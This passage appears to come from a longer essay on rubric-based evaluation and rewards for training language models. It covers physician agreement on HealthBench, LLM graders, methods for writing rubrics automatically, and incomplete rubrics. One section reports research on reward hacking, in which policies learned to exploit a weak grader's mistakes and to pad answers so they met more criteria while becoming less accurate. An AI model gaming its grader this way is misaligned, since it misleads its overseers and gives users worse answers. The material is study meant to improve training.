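Splitting a judgment into criteria might also make experts agree more often. HealthBench offers a large test of this. Each of its criteria is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 grades whether a response meets them. To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians judge responses against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Usually two physicians judged each response on a given criterion.

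GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%.

Overall, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of the verdicts were "met". Two physicians who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would disagree on about 35% of cases, so kappa is roughly 0.37, about the same as for the ordinary annotators who rated whole responses for HelpSteer2.

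Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise that the other 81.8% is specific to the case, but that share includes real differences between responses that both physicians noticed. Given a kappa of 0.37, disagreement over particular cases makes up closer to 60% of the variance.

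Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the uncertainty was in medicine itself, they disagreed on only 13.4%. Missing context and ambiguity still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement arose because a physician might judge the same case differently at another time.

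The three psychiatrists who rated mental health advice also shared a rubric, but it asked for marks from 1 to 5 on broad qualities such as empathy, which left room for large differences in strictness. HealthBench's yes-or-no questions leave less room for such differences. Its criteria also specify in advance what a response should contain, so two physicians can agree that a response recommends seeing a specialist even if only one of them thinks it should. The psychiatrists had to decide more of this themselves as they marked, so their clinical outlooks influenced the marks more. Whoever chooses HealthBench's criteria and their points still has to resolve disagreements over what matters.

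Many of HealthBench's criteria also required judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the criteria, and about 70% were labeled evaluative rather than factual or procedural. Evaluative wording was associated with slightly more disagreement.

Agreement was much higher in a test with narrower criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 pairs, each matching an output with a criterion. The outputs were research reports of about 7,000 tokens and records of coding agents' work, which averaged 49,000. Two groups of annotators gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. But the researchers had first removed criteria that depended on taste, combined several conditions or that the available evidence couldn't settle. The result shows that people can agree on well-defined criteria,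 but a rubric for a legal memo that contained only such criteria might leave out whether the advice is wise.

The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per criterion for two verdicts and the resolution of disagreements, so people can't grade every response during training. The best models were about as accurate as the annotators. With met and unmet criteria weighted equally, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 94.7% of the time on the research reports, compared with 94.5% for the annotators, and GPT-5.4 was right 89.4% of the time on the coding records, compared with 90.5%. Cheaper graders were less accurate on long records. Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1% on the reports and 71.6% on the coding records.

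The choice of grader matters in medicine as well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used 50 HealthBench cases that at least three physicians had judged. Gemini agreed with the physicians 86.5% of the time, less than a percentage point below their rate of agreement with each other, while a model called Luna agreed with them 62.7% of the time. With only 50 cases, these figures are imprecise.

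### Writing rubrics without an expert for every prompt

Having experts write and review every rubric, as OpenAI did for GDPval, is expensive for a training set with thousands of prompts. Researchers in 2026 have tried several ways to reduce this work, but most still depend on human judgments at some stage.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train a model to write rubrics. It writes criteria for each prompt, and a second model, the judge, uses them to choose between two responses. Both models receive a reward when the choice matches an existing preference label. Training alternates between them, starting with the judge because updates to the rubric writer are noisier. The system beat earlier judges and rubric-based reward models by an average of 4.7% on reward-model benchmarks.

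This removes the work of writing rubrics but still requires preference labels from people or models. The rubric writer also earns its reward by reproducing a label, even if it misses the annotator's reason for it. If annotators had favoured long memos, for example, a criterion demanding detailed coverage would reproduce their labels very well.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, write a new rubric for every pair of responses. A model first lists the differences between the two, then writes weighted criteria about those differences and compares the responses on each, from −2 to 2. Suppose memo A is slightly more accurate than memo B (+1, with a weight of 5), much less clear (−2, with a weight of 3) and equal in tone (0, with a weight of 2). The result is

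(5 × 1 + 3 × (−2) + 2 × 0) / 10 = −0.1

so memo B narrowly wins. Comparing on a graded scale keeps some of the information about size that a plain preference label discards.

The model follows a written guideline for choosing and weighing criteria. Jia and colleagues improved this guideline by having another model propose edits and keeping those that made the judgments agree best with about 2,000 human preference labels. This raised accuracy on RewardBench v2 from 85.4% to 90.7%. The method still needs human labels, but far fewer than a conventional reward model. With the same 8-billion-parameter base model, the method averaged 82.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 77.6 for a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million pairs.

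Jia and colleagues used the method to train a policy that averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for a policy trained with a conventional reward model. More than 70% of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, and the score on another fell by a point.

At the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, started from experts instead. Their agent rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained each grade, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria:

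- keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35)
- keeping names, dates and other key details (0.25)
- being specific (0.25)
- being well formed (0.15)

A model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. A rewrite with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 earns 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. This rubric score made up 15% to 45% of the reward, and the rest depended mostly on whether the search found passages containing the answer.

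Graded scores help GRPO because it learns nothing from a group of responses with identical rewards. Before training, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups under a pass-or-fail reward and 44.6% under the combined reward. The top three search results included a passage with the answer 74.0% of the time after training with the combined reward and 68.0% after training with the pass-or-fail reward. Searching with the user's original question succeeded 71.9% of the time, so the combined reward improved on that by about two points. A graded retrieval reward without the experts' criteria produced no gain, which suggests that the criteria were responsible for the improvement.

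The experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, which most expert tasks lack. The table compares the human data that each method requires.

| Method | Source of the criteria | Human data still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | A model that reads a reference answer | Reference answers, some written by experts |
| Xu and colleagues | A trained rubric writer | Preference labels, though models can supply them |
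| Jia and colleagues | A model that compares two responses | About 2,000 preference labels and some expert review |
| Bansal and colleagues | Experts' explanations of their grades | About 100 graded examples, plus known answers |

### Responses written to satisfy the list

A policy can raise its reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained policies on medical and science questions using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met, and counted a verdict as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

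In Mahmoud's experiment, the share of wrong verdicts on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which adds to the doubt about their HealthBench gains.

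The wrong verdicts fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted responses that met only part of a criterion (for example, giving the dose without the four-hour limit), responses that only implied the required claim, and responses that made a different claim on the same topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about one-seventh as many. Clearer criteria with one requirement each should prevent some of them.

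A better grader does not help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three leading models compare the original model with the policy trained using the strong medical grader. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were more complete than the original's (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

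The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts a good answer contains than to foresee every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add. Longer answers met more criteria but also contained more incorrect claims. The evidence for the rubrics' role is only correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties. The comparison also used only model judges, but these tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is fairly convincing.

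### Criteria that nobody thought to write

When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfalls, the criteria that penalize mistakes, from their rubrics, the HealthBench score did not change. They suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because they have to anticipate the mistakes the model being trained will make, which often takes human intuition and expertise. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the model that wrote the rubrics may also have been poor at identifying which criteria mattered most.

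Experts can have the same difficulty because some of their knowledge is tacit. They can recognise a bad answer without being able to state a rule against it. This may be why written criteria mostly failed to help Lin and colleagues' model predict experts' scores. Bansal and colleagues' procedure may draw out more of this knowledge, since their experts explained grades on real examples instead of writing criteria from scratch. The procedure can't reveal a problem that never occurs in the 100 examples, and Bansal and colleagues warn that the reward would then pass the experts' blind spots on to the trained agent.

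New problems also appear as the policy changes, so a rubric can go out of date much as preference labels do. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping the original rubric's requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for and repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to the list, but dropout can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

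To find such faults, somebody has to judge responses without the rubric. A law firm could have lawyers compare memos the model wrote before and after training and ask only which one they would send to the client. If the lawyers chose the earlier memos as often as the models did in Mahmoud's experiment, about 25 comparisons would usually be enough to show that preference. At GDPval's rate of $86 each, that would cost a little over $2,000, and the firm could use the lawyers' reasons to add the missing criteria to the rubric.
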